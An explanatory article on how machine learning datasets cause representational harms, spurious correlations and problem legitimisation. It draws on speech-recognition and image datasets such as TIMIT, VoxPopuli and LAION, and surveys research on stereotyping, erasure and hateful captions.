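# Representational harms, spurious correlations and problem legitimisation in machine learning datasets

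## What a dataset decides in machine learning, and three ways it can do harm

A machine learning dataset is a collection of examples that developers use to train software to do a task that nobody has written explicit rules for. In the most common form, each example pairs an input, such as a recording of speech, with the output the software should produce, such as a transcript. The people who assemble the dataset choose the task, whose voices to include, and what counts as a correct transcript.

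*Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2021), a survey of criticism of datasets in the journal *Patterns*, describes three kinds of fault in what datasets contain and how they are structured, as well as careless collection and record-keeping. The three are representational harms (bad portrayals of groups of people), spurious correlations (cues that raise a model's score but are irrelevant to the task) and problem legitimisation (a dataset can make an ill-founded task look solvable).

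### Training and testing

Automatic speech recognition, for example, turns recorded speech into text. Each example in a speech dataset pairs an audio clip with a transcript, which is the target label, the output that training treats as correct. Ciston (2025), a field guide to datasets, describes a model as something like a very complex formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. During training, the software runs a clip through the formula, compares the resulting text with the target label, adjusts the numbers slightly so that the same clip would give a closer match, and repeats the process with the next clip. The numbers come to reflect whatever regularities link the audio to the transcripts in that dataset, without anyone writing in rules about vowels or grammar.

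Accuracy on the training clips is weak evidence that a model can transcribe new speech, because a large enough model can store the training transcripts. Developers therefore keep part of the dataset out of training and use it to test the model. According to the textbook chapter *Datasets*, TIMIT, a speech dataset named after Texas Instruments and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, already had this split when it first appeared in 1988. Ciston likens the training part to a study guide and the test part to the exam. Many developers also keep a validation part, like a practice exam, to choose between designs during development.

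For speech, the usual score is the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here N is the number of words in the target transcript, and S, D and I count the words that the model substituted, deleted and inserted relative to it. The measure is only as accurate as the transcript. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) examines transcript errors in VoxPopuli, a widely used dataset of European Parliament speeches. In one example, the speaker says "we should return to Geneva format", but the transcript has "the Geneva format". A model that outputs exactly what the speaker said is marked as missing one word in seven, an error rate of 14%, while a model that outputs the mistake gets an error rate of zero. By the paper's count, 40% of the test clips contain at least one error, though only about 3% of the words are affected.

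This is why Paullada and colleagues avoid the common terms "ground truth" and "gold standard". They write that target labels are "neither objective nor necessarily representative of reality".

Even with perfect transcripts, a test score supports a narrower conclusion than people often draw from it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives three standard conditions for a score to generalise: the model must be independent of the test data, the examples must be drawn independently from the same distribution, and there must be enough of them. Models become less independent of the test data when a whole field tunes them against one test set for years. When Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, models did roughly 11 to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking held.

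The same-distribution condition fails whenever someone uses the model on a different sort of recording. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) examined models trained on LibriSpeech, a dataset of audiobook readings. These models matched or beat a human transcriber on held-out LibriSpeech clips, but made about twice as many errors as the human on other speech datasets. Radford and colleagues favour the explanation that the human, unlike the models, had not practised on LibriSpeech before the test. So model rankings seem to carry over to new datasets fairly well, at least for images, but absolute scores do not.

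### Task, dataset, benchmark and capability

Paullada and colleagues take their vocabulary from Schlangen, a computational linguist at the University of Potsdam. Schlangen set out the scheme at length in *Language Tasks and Language Games* (2019) and condensed it in *Targeting the Benchmark* (2020).

A task is a mapping from one kind of input to one kind of output, and it can be defined in two ways. An intensional definition describes the mapping in words, such as "the output is a transcription of the speech in the audio". An extensional definition lists examples, {(x₁, y₁), …, (xₘ, yₘ)}, where each x is a clip and each y its transcript, and this list is the dataset. Defining the task this way assumes that each y is the output the description would give for its x.

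A model is trained on the list, so a gap between the list and the description shows up in the model. Radford and colleagues ran into this while developing Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. Early versions tended to output speakers' names, which were almost always wrong, because many transcripts on the web name the speaker but a 30-second clip rarely reveals who it is. A name that nobody spoke is a mistake under the intensional definition, but it was part of the right answer under the extensional one. The team fixed the problem by briefly training the model further on transcripts without speaker names.

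Some gaps reflect convention more than error. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) note in *Open ASR Leaderboard* that LibriSpeech leaves out fillers such as "um", while the AMI corpus of recorded meetings keeps them. The phrase "transcribe the audio" does not specify whether to include fillers, so whoever writes the transcribers' instructions decides, and the dataset reflects that decision.

Schlangen separates two checks on a dataset. Verifying it means checking that each pair is correct under the intensional definition, a test the Geneva transcript fails. Validating it means arguing that the pairs, taken together, represent the task well. In Schlangen's example, a set of giraffe photographs with accurate captions exemplifies giraffe description rather than image description. Similarly, flawless transcripts of audiobooks alone would poorly represent speech recognition in general. Verification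 has established methods, while validation relies mostly on argument, which may be partly why validation gets less attention.

A benchmark is a dataset plus a score, used to compare systems. The Open ASR Leaderboard, for instance, compares 86 speech recognisers across 12 datasets, and in March 2026 the best average word error rate on short English clips was 5.42%. The value of such a score depends on why people care about the task. Paullada and colleagues, following Schlangen, give two possible reasons. The first is that transcription may be useful in itself, in which case the benchmark is sound if the task fits the real use and the test clips resemble the recordings users will supply.

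A task may also matter as evidence of a capability, a human-like ability such as understanding speech. In Schlangen's reconstruction of the argument, doing task T requires a set of capabilities C_T, which belong to the larger set C_L that competent language users have, so a model of T is progress towards a model of language competence. The first step is open to doubt, because even if people can do the task only by using a certain capability, a model may get the same answers from a statistical pattern that no person would notice. The capability must also be defined independently of the task, or the claim is only that a system good at T is good at T. A low word error rate is decent evidence that a system can transcribe recordings like those in the test, but much weaker evidence that it understands speech.

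Schlangen notes that in language benchmarks as of 2020, the same dataset supplied both the training material and the test. A good result therefore showed that a method could learn the task from that dataset, not that an already working system had the ability.

### From hired speakers to the open web

TIMIT holds about five hours of speech from 630 people, mostly Texas Instruments employees, who each read ten sentences. Its makers documented it so thoroughly that anyone can look up the speakers' recorded sex, race and dialect region. As methods needed more data, researchers began to dismiss this kind of work as "slow and expensive to acquire", a phrase Paullada and colleagues quote from the period. The makers of ImageNet took candidate photographs from search engines and the photo-sharing site Flickr. About 49,000 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small paid jobs, then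 labelled them by judging whether each picture matched the word that had retrieved it. That question is easier to answer than an open request to name what the picture shows, but it is also more leading.

Speech data later moved to the web too. Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, audited nearly 4,000 public datasets and found that speech data used to come mainly from phone calls, recruited speakers and audiobooks. Since 2018 internet video has become the largest source, with nearly a million hours from YouTube compared with less than 100,000 from the next largest source. To train Whisper, the OpenAI team gathered 680,000 hours of web audio that already had transcripts, while a typical academic dataset had about 1,000 hours. They wrote none of the transcripts and focused on filtering them, especially on removing those produced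 by other speech recognisers, so that Whisper would not learn those systems' quirks.

Developers now use such text on purpose. The *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes training the audio component of a recogniser on about 40 million hours of speech with machine-made labels. The *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) lists Whisper among the systems that labelled a later recogniser's training data. Each of these labels is a model's estimate of what somebody said. One person listening around the clock would need more than 4,500 years to check 40 million hours by ear.

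Scale helped Whisper come close to human robustness across different kinds of recording, without any training on the LibriSpeech dataset. But even as datasets have grown, Longpre and colleagues found no significant improvement since 2013 in how evenly they cover the world's languages and regions.

General models broke further from the older pattern. Developers first train them on an enormous mixed collection of data and only later adapt them to particular tasks. For text, the first stage usually consists of predicting the next word in a passage. The label is whatever word came next, so no annotator has to supply it and no task designer has to say what the data are for. Qwen3-ASR, a speech recogniser, follows this newer approach. It started from a general model that had processed 3 trillion tokens (the small units into which software cuts its data) of audio, images and text, and training on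 a far smaller set of speech examples then specialised it in transcription.

A general model gets its task description from the user's instruction instead of from a dataset. No list of pairs in its main training data represents "transcription" or "summary", so there is nothing to verify in Schlangen's sense. Test data also become separate from training data. Of the language-model benchmarks that *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviews, 275 supply only a test set and 96 supply training, validation and test sets together. This separation partly answers Schlangen's complaint, since the test is again applied to a system that exists independently of it. But *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) points out that when developers keep their training data secret, it is hard to tell whether the test items were in it.

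Faults also become harder to trace. A bad label in a dataset for one task distorts that task, but in a general collection it might affect many uses or none. According to *Datasets*, it is largely an open question when biases carry over from this first stage of training.

### Three harms in the data

A dataset causes representational harm when it portrays a social group unfavourably, demeans it or fails to recognise it. TIMIT's documentation mentions speakers left off the disc because of "foreign accents or other extreme speech and/or hearing abnormalities". This wording classes a foreign accent as an abnormality. If a dictation service then works badly for people with foreign accents, they suffer an allocative harm, the unfair loss of a resource or opportunity.

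A spurious correlation is a link between an input feature and the target label that a model should not rely on, although researchers disagree about why. Lebryk and colleagues tested 11 open speech models on VoxPopuli's faulty transcripts. The six models with the lowest word error rates reproduced 18 to 30% of the transcript errors, while models with word error rates of 6.5% or more reproduced at most 10%. Many models reproduced fewer of the errors when a generic synthetic voice read the same words.

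Problem legitimisation is the way a dataset makes a task appear meaningful, feasible or worth doing. Suppose someone paired voice recordings with ratings of the speakers' honesty. The result would look like a transcription dataset, and any model would get a score on it, whether or not honesty can be heard in a voice.

These harms are "dataset-level" in the sense that someone can find the fault in the data before anyone deploys a model. Readers of TIMIT's documentation can see that 26 of its 630 speakers are Black. Lebryk and colleagues found VoxPopuli's errors by having four speech recognisers check the transcripts, and 93% of the errors that all four flagged also appeared in a set of human corrections. Finding the fault in the honesty dataset takes a question about theory, which someone could ask before making any recordings. Inspecting a dataset may well involve training a model as a probe,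 but it does not require a product with users.

The term identifies where a fault lies but not how much damage it causes. *Datasets* distinguishes harms inherent in a dataset from "downstream" harms, which come from models trained on it. It cautions that imbalances and stereotypes pass from data to models only sometimes, and in ways that are hard to predict. Some harms begin entirely downstream. For example, an audit of the training data will not reveal that a court relies on unchecked automatic transcripts.

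### The survey behind the grouping

Paullada and colleagues focus mainly on computer vision and language processing. They review criticism of dataset design, then attempts to repair datasets or train models around their flaws. Finally, they review the field's habits, including its fixation on benchmark scores, its treatment of paid annotators and its handling of privacy and copyright. A shorter version, *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020), had circulated eleven months earlier. In it, the section on "representational harms" had the milder heading "representational concerns".

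Paullada and colleagues wrote a narrative review and give no search procedure or rule for including or excluding studies. They support their claim that these problems are "endemic to many machine learning datasets" with individual cases, many of them striking, rather than a measured rate. The cases show that the faults exist in prominent datasets, but not how common they are across the thousands of others.

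They do not claim to be neutral either. They want researchers to collect data carefully, keep it tied to its original context, and design datasets with domain experts and the people affected. They doubt that repairing datasets is enough, because a better-balanced or better-filtered dataset is still no use if the task was badly conceived. They accept that making datasets this way would take more time, money and effort.

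## What counts as representational harm

Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach contrasted "representational harm" with allocative harm in a 2017 conference paper, *The Problem With Bias*. Paullada and colleagues used the phrase as a heading about four years later. Much of the early research on fairness in machine learning dealt with systems that give jobs, loans or housing to some people and refuse them to others, while the new term covered harm that involves no refusal.

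Crawford presented the distinction the same year in a keynote at NIPS (now NeurIPS), a major machine learning conference. According to Gizmodo (2017), Crawford's example of an allocative harm was a bank's software repeatedly denying mortgages to women. Representational harm occurs when systems "reinforce the subordination of some groups along the lines of identity", whether or not anyone loses a resource.

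A representational harm can lead to an allocative one. Crawford cited a 2013 report by Latanya Sweeney, who found that searching for a "black-sounding" name brought up adverts for criminal background checks. An employer who looks up an applicant and sees such an advert may reject them, which is an allocative harm. Crawford considered the association harmful even when it doesn't affect a hiring decision, because it affects how society sees Black people.

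An auditor can count refused mortgages, but with the adverts it is much less obvious whether to count the adverts themselves or the people who came to think differently after seeing them. Much of the later disagreement is about that choice.

### Stereotyping, demeaning and erasure

Blodgett (2021), in *Sociolinguistically Driven Approaches for Just Natural Language Processing*, proposed a taxonomy of harms from language software. It includes stereotyping, denigration, erasure and alienation, along with worse service for some groups and a reduced ability to take part in public debate. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, revised the list for image tagging, in which software attaches descriptive words to pictures. Both taxonomies contain the same three core types, though Blodgett's name for demeaning is "denigration and stigmatization":

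- Stereotyping spreads an over-generalised belief about a group that helps to keep the group in a lower position. Some image taggers, for instance, systematically tag female doctors as "nurse".
- Demeaning a group means suggesting that its members deserve less respect than other people. A tagger does this when it labels a religious group's wedding clothes "costume".
- Erasure is a failure to recognise a group, or things bound up with its identity. A tagger with words for Christian objects but none for a menorah erases Judaism.

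The fault in the menorah example may lie in the list of permitted tags, which somebody draws up before training starts.

Katzman and colleagues add a fourth type, reifying, or treating social groups as natural and fixed. A system that recognises two genders and assigns them by appearance reifies gender. They also hold that representational harm concerns the standing of a whole group, and so affects all its members. Software that assigns a gender to a stranger's photograph denies that person the chance to self-identify. Katzman and colleagues therefore class this denial as a harm to the individual that can lead to representational harm, rather than as a representational harm itself.

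### Is the harm in the behaviour or in the effect?

In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) object that writers on AI use "harm" both for what a system does, such as stereotyping, and for what happens to people, such as being shut out of public debate. This makes it hard to know what a given test measures. To separate the two, they use speech act theory, a theory of language that the philosopher J. L. Austin published in 1962. It distinguishes the words a person utters, the act they perform by uttering them, and the consequence. For example, somebody who asks "Can you pass the salt?" utters certain words, makes a request by uttering them, and may then get the salt.

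On this scheme stereotyping, demeaning and erasure are acts. Representational harm is a consequence of them, namely the entrenchment of a harmful social hierarchy, an arrangement that gives some groups more power, status or resources than others. Corvi and colleagues also tighten the definitions of the acts:

- A stereotype treats a group's members as alike and different from other people, and makes some trait a mark of genuine membership ("Gay men are not very masculine").
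- A demeaning remark sets a group apart and disempowers it without making any trait a test of membership ("Obviously bisexuals are messed up").
- An erasing remark denies differences that matter socially ("There is no way that bisexuality is a real thing").

All three sentences come from ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset for training detectors of toxic language.

Corvi and colleagues formally define representational harm by its effects. But they also hold that a hierarchy becomes more entrenched whenever a representation involving it appears again, so the harm occurs when the system produces the output, whether or not readers' beliefs or feelings change. This makes testing easier, because testers need only the system's outputs. The drawback is that "this sentence entrenches a hierarchy" sounds like a claim about society that evidence could refute, when the definition more or less guarantees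 that it is true.

In *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, Chien and Danks (2024) criticise definitions of representational harm that rely on behaviour. In an informal survey of the literature, they found nine recurring types of representational harm, all of which referred to observable behaviour except the denial of self-identification. They argue that such definitions assume people come to accept the bad portrayals they encounter, and so ignore critical reasoning and personal experience. They instead define representational harm as changes in people's beliefs, attention, intentions or emotions that may leave them worse off. For example, suppose an algorithm rates an applicant as a credit risk but still approves the loan. The applicant has lost no resource but may wrongly come to think less of themselves, which Chien and Danks argue can be a representational harm.

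Psychologists already have questionnaires for some of these changes, such as stress, social anxiety and regret over decisions, but they are hard to use on a chatbot's users. Developers would have to question people before and after a conversation, perhaps follow them for years, and then attribute a drop in self-esteem to one exchange among thousands. Chien and Danks accept that developers will often have to rely on behavioural signs instead, treating them as evidence of the harm rather than the harm itself.

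So the two groups may count many of the same things as harms, but they disagree when a system's behaviour and its effect on people diverge. If a system produces a degrading sentence and its only reader dismisses it, Corvi and colleagues still count a harm, while Chien and Danks would ask whose thoughts or feelings changed. The behavioural definition seems better suited to comparing systems or datasets, because two people can check the same text, but it is a poor basis for judging how much damage a system has done. Neither paper measured an effect on anyone, so the dispute is so far about what to look for.

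### Erasure needs a picture of what is missing

Identifying an erasure requires some idea of what should have been there, whereas a slur is visible on the page. Earlier definitions of erasure, such as "lack of adequate representation", leave "adequate" undefined. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026), a paper on natural language processing, breaks the judgement into six components that anyone alleging erasure should spell out.

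Their main example is a program that summarises news. Given an article about a police shooting, it writes that a man "died in an officer-involved shooting". The components work out as follows:

- The target, the thing erased, is the role of the police in the death.
- The object of analysis, where the erasure shows, is the summary.
- The base knowledge, which the summary ought to reflect, is the article.
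- The background conditions are the unjust patterns that the summary risks repeating, here the news media's habit of playing down police violence.
- The alternative is a version that repeats the pattern less: "police officers shot and killed him".
- The de-emphasis is the difference between the two versions, in this case wording that hides who fired.

An object meant to reflect the base knowledge erases a target when it gives the target less emphasis than an alternative that does less to reproduce the background conditions. The definition includes the base knowledge because it would be unfair to fault an object for omitting information that wasn't available. If the article had not revealed who fired, for example, nobody could blame the summary for leaving it out.

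Liu and colleagues applied the scheme to nine earlier papers on erasure and found that few of them stated the better alternative. One paper measured how likely a language model was to complete "I am from" with each country's name, and compared the result with that country's share of the world's English speakers. Liu and colleagues ask why the two should match, since the comparison could equally have used, say, the nationalities of the model's users. Their definition does not answer such questions, so people who disagree about which patterns are unjust will still disagree about what counts as erasure. But they can identify which component they disagree on.

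Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2026), in *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement*, tested Corvi and colleagues' account of erasure with 23 people in six two-hour workshops in New York. Participants described and defined erasure themselves, then sorted example sentences, before reading the researchers' definition. They largely agreed that erasure disempowers groups and reinforces hierarchies, but they made some finer distinctions than those in the taxonomy. They judged "This event is limited to women only" exclusionary but not erasure. They called a longer version erasure because it added that trans women should make their own spaces, which implied that trans women are not women.

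Participants also described things that the definition misses. Some counted it as erasure when people use a group's cultural work without credit, as when a company sells Mahjong to white customers as an original creation. Others objected to labels such as "anti-vaxxer" that let listeners dismiss a speaker without hearing them out, although these labels describe opinions more than social groups. Most importantly for datasets, one participant would not call a single love story about a heterosexual couple erasure, but would if a system still assumed the couple was heterosexual after 100 prompts. Corvi and colleagues' taxonomy classifies individual utterances, so it has trouble with erasure that appears only across many of them. Much of the erasure in a dataset of millions of examples may be of this kind.

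Nguyen and colleagues report that their participants leaned politically liberal and tended to approve the definition once they saw it, so their agreement is fairly weak support for it. The gaps are more informative because nothing in the definition would have suggested them.

### Four hard cases

Corvi and colleagues count flattering and neutral generalisations as stereotypes, including the "model minority" myth. By that standard, a text dataset that repeatedly praises one ethnic minority as hard-working and good at mathematics contains a stereotype, even though it does not obviously show the group "in a less favorable light than others", the first test in the standard definition. They are not entirely consistent about how to classify praise, since their taxonomy lists glorifying a group under the category of demeaning. Chien and Danks also treat such praise as harmful, citing research that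 members of "model minorities" may suffer stress and low self-esteem and find their feelings dismissed. It seems right to count this as a harm, and a search for hostile words would miss it. The dataset can spread the stereotype, but the praise burdens people only when somebody reads it there or in a model's output and comes to expect something of them.

It is harder to decide whether an accurate association counts as representational harm. Chien and Danks argue that it may be permissible to depict less-educated people as less creditworthy if that describes the present economy. The information could help governments widen access to credit, and deleting it could lead lenders to approve loans without the support that borrowers need. However, an accurate association can still be harmful. Katzman and colleagues describe taggers that apply words for professions more often to pictures of men and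 words for appearance more often to pictures of women. Even if every tag is correct, the overall pattern suggests that work matters for men and appearance matters for women. Some of Nguyen and colleagues' participants had a similar worry about omission, and asked whether a system that reports white Americans to be more educated than other groups should also explain why.

The effect of a true association depends heavily on how people use it. A table of loan repayments by education level harms nobody by itself. It can do harm if a lender treats a group's average as a fact about each applicant, or if a chatbot presents it as a description of what people in that group are like. Image tags are a little different because the people who chose them decided what to mention, so the data is slanted before any model exists, though the slant has no effect until it reaches an audience.

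Chien and Danks suggest judging changes against a "moral baseline" instead of the status quo. If a system shows only White or Asian men when someone asks for a computer scientist, varying the pictures takes away a benefit that men were not entitled to. The original results were also inaccurate, because most computer scientists, but not all, are White or Asian men. The suggestion is sensible, but data cannot determine where the baseline lies.

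In the third case, an annotator tags a stranger's photograph in a dataset with an insult, and nobody ever opens or uses the file. On Chien and Danks's account, this harms nobody, except perhaps the annotator, because the label changes nobody else's thoughts or feelings. Corvi and colleagues' theory gives no clear answer. They say that reproducing a representation entrenches a hierarchy, but their examples are system outputs, and it is hard to count a stored file as an utterance. Katzman and colleagues discuss checks that search training data for offensive tags, but the reason they give for caring about tags is that people read them.

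The best argument that the unseen label is harmful in itself comes from self-identification. Somebody has classified the person in the photograph without asking, even if the person never finds out. Many people would more readily call this a wrong than a harm, and it concerns an individual's autonomy more than a group's standing. For the group, the label looks more like a hazard, like a badly stored chemical that hasn't leaked. Once a model is trained on the file, the label can influence outputs that many people read, even if nobody reads the label itself.

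Developers may try to clean a dataset with a blocklist, discarding any text that contains a listed slur. But some groups have reclaimed slurs once used against them, so the filter discards their conversations along with the abuse. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (Harvey, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) gives this as an example of a method that scales easily but ignores context. Liu and colleagues note that blocklists can also suppress discussion of race. Similarly, when the blogging site Tumblr banned "adult content", it also removed posts from queer communities.

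Corvi and colleagues' definition fits this case badly because deleting text is different from making a remark. Liu and colleagues' scheme fits better, though they developed it mainly for system outputs and only mention the selection of training data as something it could analyse. In their scheme, the target would be the group's own speech, the base knowledge would be the text that the dataset is supposed to sample, and the alternative would be a filter that distinguishes abuse from reclaimed use. How the loss affects people depends on where the filter acts. Tumblr's ban hurt people directly because it took down posts they had written and wanted others to read. Dropping the same posts from a training set leaves them online, so the loss reaches the group mainly through a model that has learned less about how its members talk. Someone who inspects the cleaned dataset will see nothing offensive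 and could easily conclude that the filtering had worked well.

Preventing one of these harms can therefore cause another. Katzman and colleagues suggest deciding which harms to prioritise based on how the system will be used. A social media platform might drop tags for social groups to avoid insulting anyone, while developers of a tool that describes pictures to blind people might decide that leaving groups out is worse than an occasional wrong tag.

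### What practitioners say about measurement

Even with a settled definition, a measurement does not reveal which harm it is about. Katzman and colleagues sort existing tests of image taggers into five kinds, and show that each kind can detect every one of their four harms. For stereotyping, a tester might do any of the following:

- look for tags such as "girly";
- compare how often men and women receive tags for professions;
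- compare how accurately the system tags male and female doctors;
- swap in a similar photograph of a chief executive of another gender and see whether the tags change;
- examine which part of a picture led the system to a wrong "man" tag.

Only the first two can be applied to a dataset without a model. They are also the crudest, because somebody has to decide in advance which tags are bad or what distribution would be fair.

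Harvey and colleagues interviewed 12 people, mostly at big technology companies and AI start-ups, whose jobs included testing systems built on large language models for representational harm. All 12 had run into obstacles that kept them from using public datasets, benchmarks and tools. None of the instruments they mentioned was used by more than two of them, and five had found no public instrument useful enough to adopt.

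Participants complained most often about construct validity. Many felt unable to use an instrument because its makers had never clearly defined the harm it was meant to measure. One participant examined a dataset meant to measure gender bias in hate-speech detectors and found that many examples merely contained gendered words. Another said that every public benchmark their team used had a few nonsensical rows, which made them doubt the rest. Half the participants were uneasy about using public test data at all, since a model may have trained on it.

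Participants also had more practical difficulties. A tool might return a score without indicating what level is cause for concern. One participant asked, "when will this number become problematic?" Several participants gave low priority to measuring harms they had no plan for fixing. This is understandable when time is short, but it means the harms that are hardest to fix may also be the least measured. Many participants built their own tests from private data, so outsiders cannot easily check these tests. Participants did not have these difficulties with things they could observe directly, such as whether a system outputs phone numbers.

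Harvey and colleagues do not claim that these problems are typical. Their 73 cold emails to potential participants led to one interview, and they suspect that people with complaints were more willing to talk. They also interviewed only in English. One participant, who speaks a European language with few digital resources, had considered building an instrument for it but decided against it because few people were likely to use it.

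## Harmful portrayals in datasets, and how much of them models inherit

A dataset can portray a group badly by containing too few examples of it, linking it too often to certain words or scenes, or attaching degrading labels or content to it. In *SoUnD Framework*, a guide to auditing large collections of text and images, Díaz, Dev and colleagues similarly ask who is in the data, what content is in it, and how the two are associated.

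The difference between a shortage and a skewed link has a simple mathematical form. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, define a measure of each for captioned pictures. For one group and one word, the measures come to:

representation bias = |target share − actual share|

association bias = |P(word | man) − P(word | woman)|

Suppose an auditor thinks a dataset should show men and women equally often, but 80% of its pictures show men. Its representation bias is 0.3. If the word "pilot" applies to 3% of the men's pictures and 1% of the women's, the association bias for that word is 0.02. Adding more pictures of women from the same source would reduce the representation bias but not the association bias, because "pilot" would apply to 1% of the new pictures too. Neither formula can be used to choose the target share or detect slurs, and a photograph labelled with a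 slur degrades the person in it even if the dataset is balanced.

### Missing faces, slurs and withdrawn datasets

The best-known study of under-representation is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They found that prominent face datasets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, and that commercial programs for classifying faces as male or female made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. The companies later released versions with a smaller gap in accuracy between groups. Buolamwini and Gebru could not inspect the companies' training data, so they did not measure whether under-representation had caused the mistakes, though they reasonably inferred that it had.

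Paullada and colleagues list similar shortages in other datasets. Pictures for training self-driving cars to detect pedestrians include too few darker-skinned people. OntoNotes, a text dataset for working out whom a pronoun refers to, has few female pronouns. Researchers still do such counts. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026), for example, estimates the age, gender, race and emotion of faces in a sample of web images. Paullada and colleagues also cite the sceptical view that "inclusion", the usual remedy, may leave in place the hierarchy that produced the shortage.

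The same literature describes many skewed associations. Image datasets associate men and women with stereotypically different activities, and a dataset for detecting toxic comments associated words for queer identities with the "toxic" label.

The best-known degrading labels were in ImageNet, where Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen found photographs of people labelled with racial slurs and other insults. ImageNet's makers then removed many of the pictures of people. Abeba Birhane and Vinay Prabhu looked at other datasets that used the same category scheme and found pornographic pictures of women, some taken or shared without consent. As a result, the makers of one of these datasets, Tiny Images, withdrew it completely. Its pictures, about 80 million of them, were too many to check by hand and, at 32 by 32 pixels, often too small to make out.

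### Hateful captions in LAION

The larger image datasets that came next had no chosen list of categories. LAION, a non-profit, built its datasets from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. It paired each image with its alt text, the description a web page gives for people who can't see the image. An insult in the alt text can therefore enter the dataset even if nobody working on the dataset wrote or approved it.

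Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, compared two of these datasets, LAION-400M with 400 million pairs and LAION-2B-en with about 2.3 billion. They sampled 3.2 million captions from the smaller and 12.8 million from the larger, and ran them through pysentimiento, a program trained to detect misogyny and racism. It gives each caption a score from 0 to 1 for being hateful, for targeting someone and for being aggressive. A caption counted if any of the three scores was above 0.5:

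hate content rate = 100 × captions above 0.5 / captions sampled

The rate was 0.298% in LAION-400M and 0.344% in LAION-2B-en, a rise of about 15%. Birhane and colleagues give a more cautious figure of nearly 12%, which compares the top of the smaller dataset's confidence interval (0.304%) with the bottom of the larger one's (0.341%). By either measure, the increase is less than one caption in every two thousand, but a rate of 0.344% means roughly 8 million captions in LAION-2B-en.

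It is less clear that size caused the rise. LAION had also lowered the score required for a caption to count as matching its picture from 0.30 to 0.28, which Birhane and colleagues suggest as one possible explanation. The detector also makes mistakes. It gave a joke asking readers to tell a man to burn his trousers a score of 0.517 for aggression, just enough to count. Such errors matter more for the total than for the comparison between the datasets, because the same program scored both.

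An earlier version of the paper, *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), also tested two CLIP models, which score how well a piece of text fits a picture. The models had the same design, and one was trained on each dataset. The team showed both models 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database. For each portrait, the model had to choose between "human being" and seven offensive labels, such as "criminal" and "suspicious person".

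The share of the Black men labelled "criminal" rose from 14% with the model trained on the smaller dataset to 77.4% with the one trained on the larger dataset. For the Black women, it rose from 21.2% to 41.3%. Across all the portraits, the share labelled "human being" fell from 18.6% to 9.4%, while accuracy on ImageNet, the usual measure of progress, improved slightly.

This result is alarming, but it comes from one pair of models and a test in which seven of the eight possible answers were insults. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) describes a follow-up by Birhane's team that covered 14 models. The extra data again made some large models more likely to label Black and Latino men "criminal", but it made some smaller models less likely to. A small rise in hateful captions also seems unlikely to explain a fivefold rise in one label. Ordinary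 captions that no hate detector would flag, such as news reports, may be responsible.

### Labelling 200 million people

To find out whether models inherit a dataset's associations, researchers need to know who is in the pictures, which alt text often leaves out. Girrbach and colleagues therefore set out to label every visible person in LAION-400M. LAION distributes links rather than pictures, and some links had died, but a 2022 download still had about 91% of the original pairs. The gender labels took four steps:

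1. A detection program drew a box around each person it found. The team discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because below that size software no longer agreed reliably with people about gender. That left 199,931,986 boxes in about 108 million pictures.
2. Three language models that accept images labelled 3 million of the boxes "male", "female", "mixed" or "unclear".
3. The team selected 100,000 of these boxes, almost all of them cases where the three models agreed, and used 80% of them to train a smaller classifier.
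4. The classifier labelled the remaining boxes.

For race and ethnicity, the team used seven categories and started from captions that contained a relevant word, such as the name of a country. They took a million boxes per category and kept a box only if all three models agreed with one another and with the caption. They kept 33.5% of the candidates for "Black" but only 2.7% for "Latino". They then trained the classifier on 20,000 boxes per category. Selecting for agreement gives cleaner labels, but it also means the classifier learned each category mostly from people whose appearance fits the patterns the models had already learned.

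On boxes held back from training, the classifiers matched the labels 97.2% of the time for gender and about 87% for race and ethnicity. These figures somewhat overstate their accuracy, because the test used only labels on which the models had already agreed, which excluded most of the hard cases.

The check against human judgement is more informative. Two people labelled 648 images, and neither labelled anyone male whom the classifier had labelled female, or the reverse. The disagreements about gender involved the labels "unclear" and "mixed". For example, when most of a person was hidden, the classifier sometimes assigned a gender based on clothing.

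For race and ethnicity, the team reported Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when two labellers agree no more than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.638 on average between the classifier and a person, and 0.654 between the two people. So the classifier agreed with a person about as well as another person did, but people often disagreed, especially over who looked White, Latino or Middle Eastern.

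The labels therefore record how people look to others, and nobody asked the people pictured how they identify. This comes close to reifying social groups, which Katzman and colleagues warn about. An audit of representational harm at this scale seems hard to do without causing a little of the same harm. Girrbach and colleagues acknowledge the risk of reification, accept that using only two genders contributes to the erasure of non-binary people, and release the gender and race labels only on request.

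About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. White people account for about 28%, roughly four times as many as the next largest group, Black people. The classifier marked more than half of the boxes "unclear" for race, and did so more often for White people than for others, so the true White share is probably higher. The team found similar proportions in CC12M, another dataset of web images, which suggests the imbalance isn't specific to LAION.

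### Who appears with crime words

Girrbach and colleagues next collected every picture whose caption contained one of 63 crime words, such as "burglar", "fraud" or "suspect". They set aside pictures where the group was mixed or unclear, and compared each group's share of the rest with its usual share of the dataset:

relative change = (share among crime captions − baseline share) / baseline share

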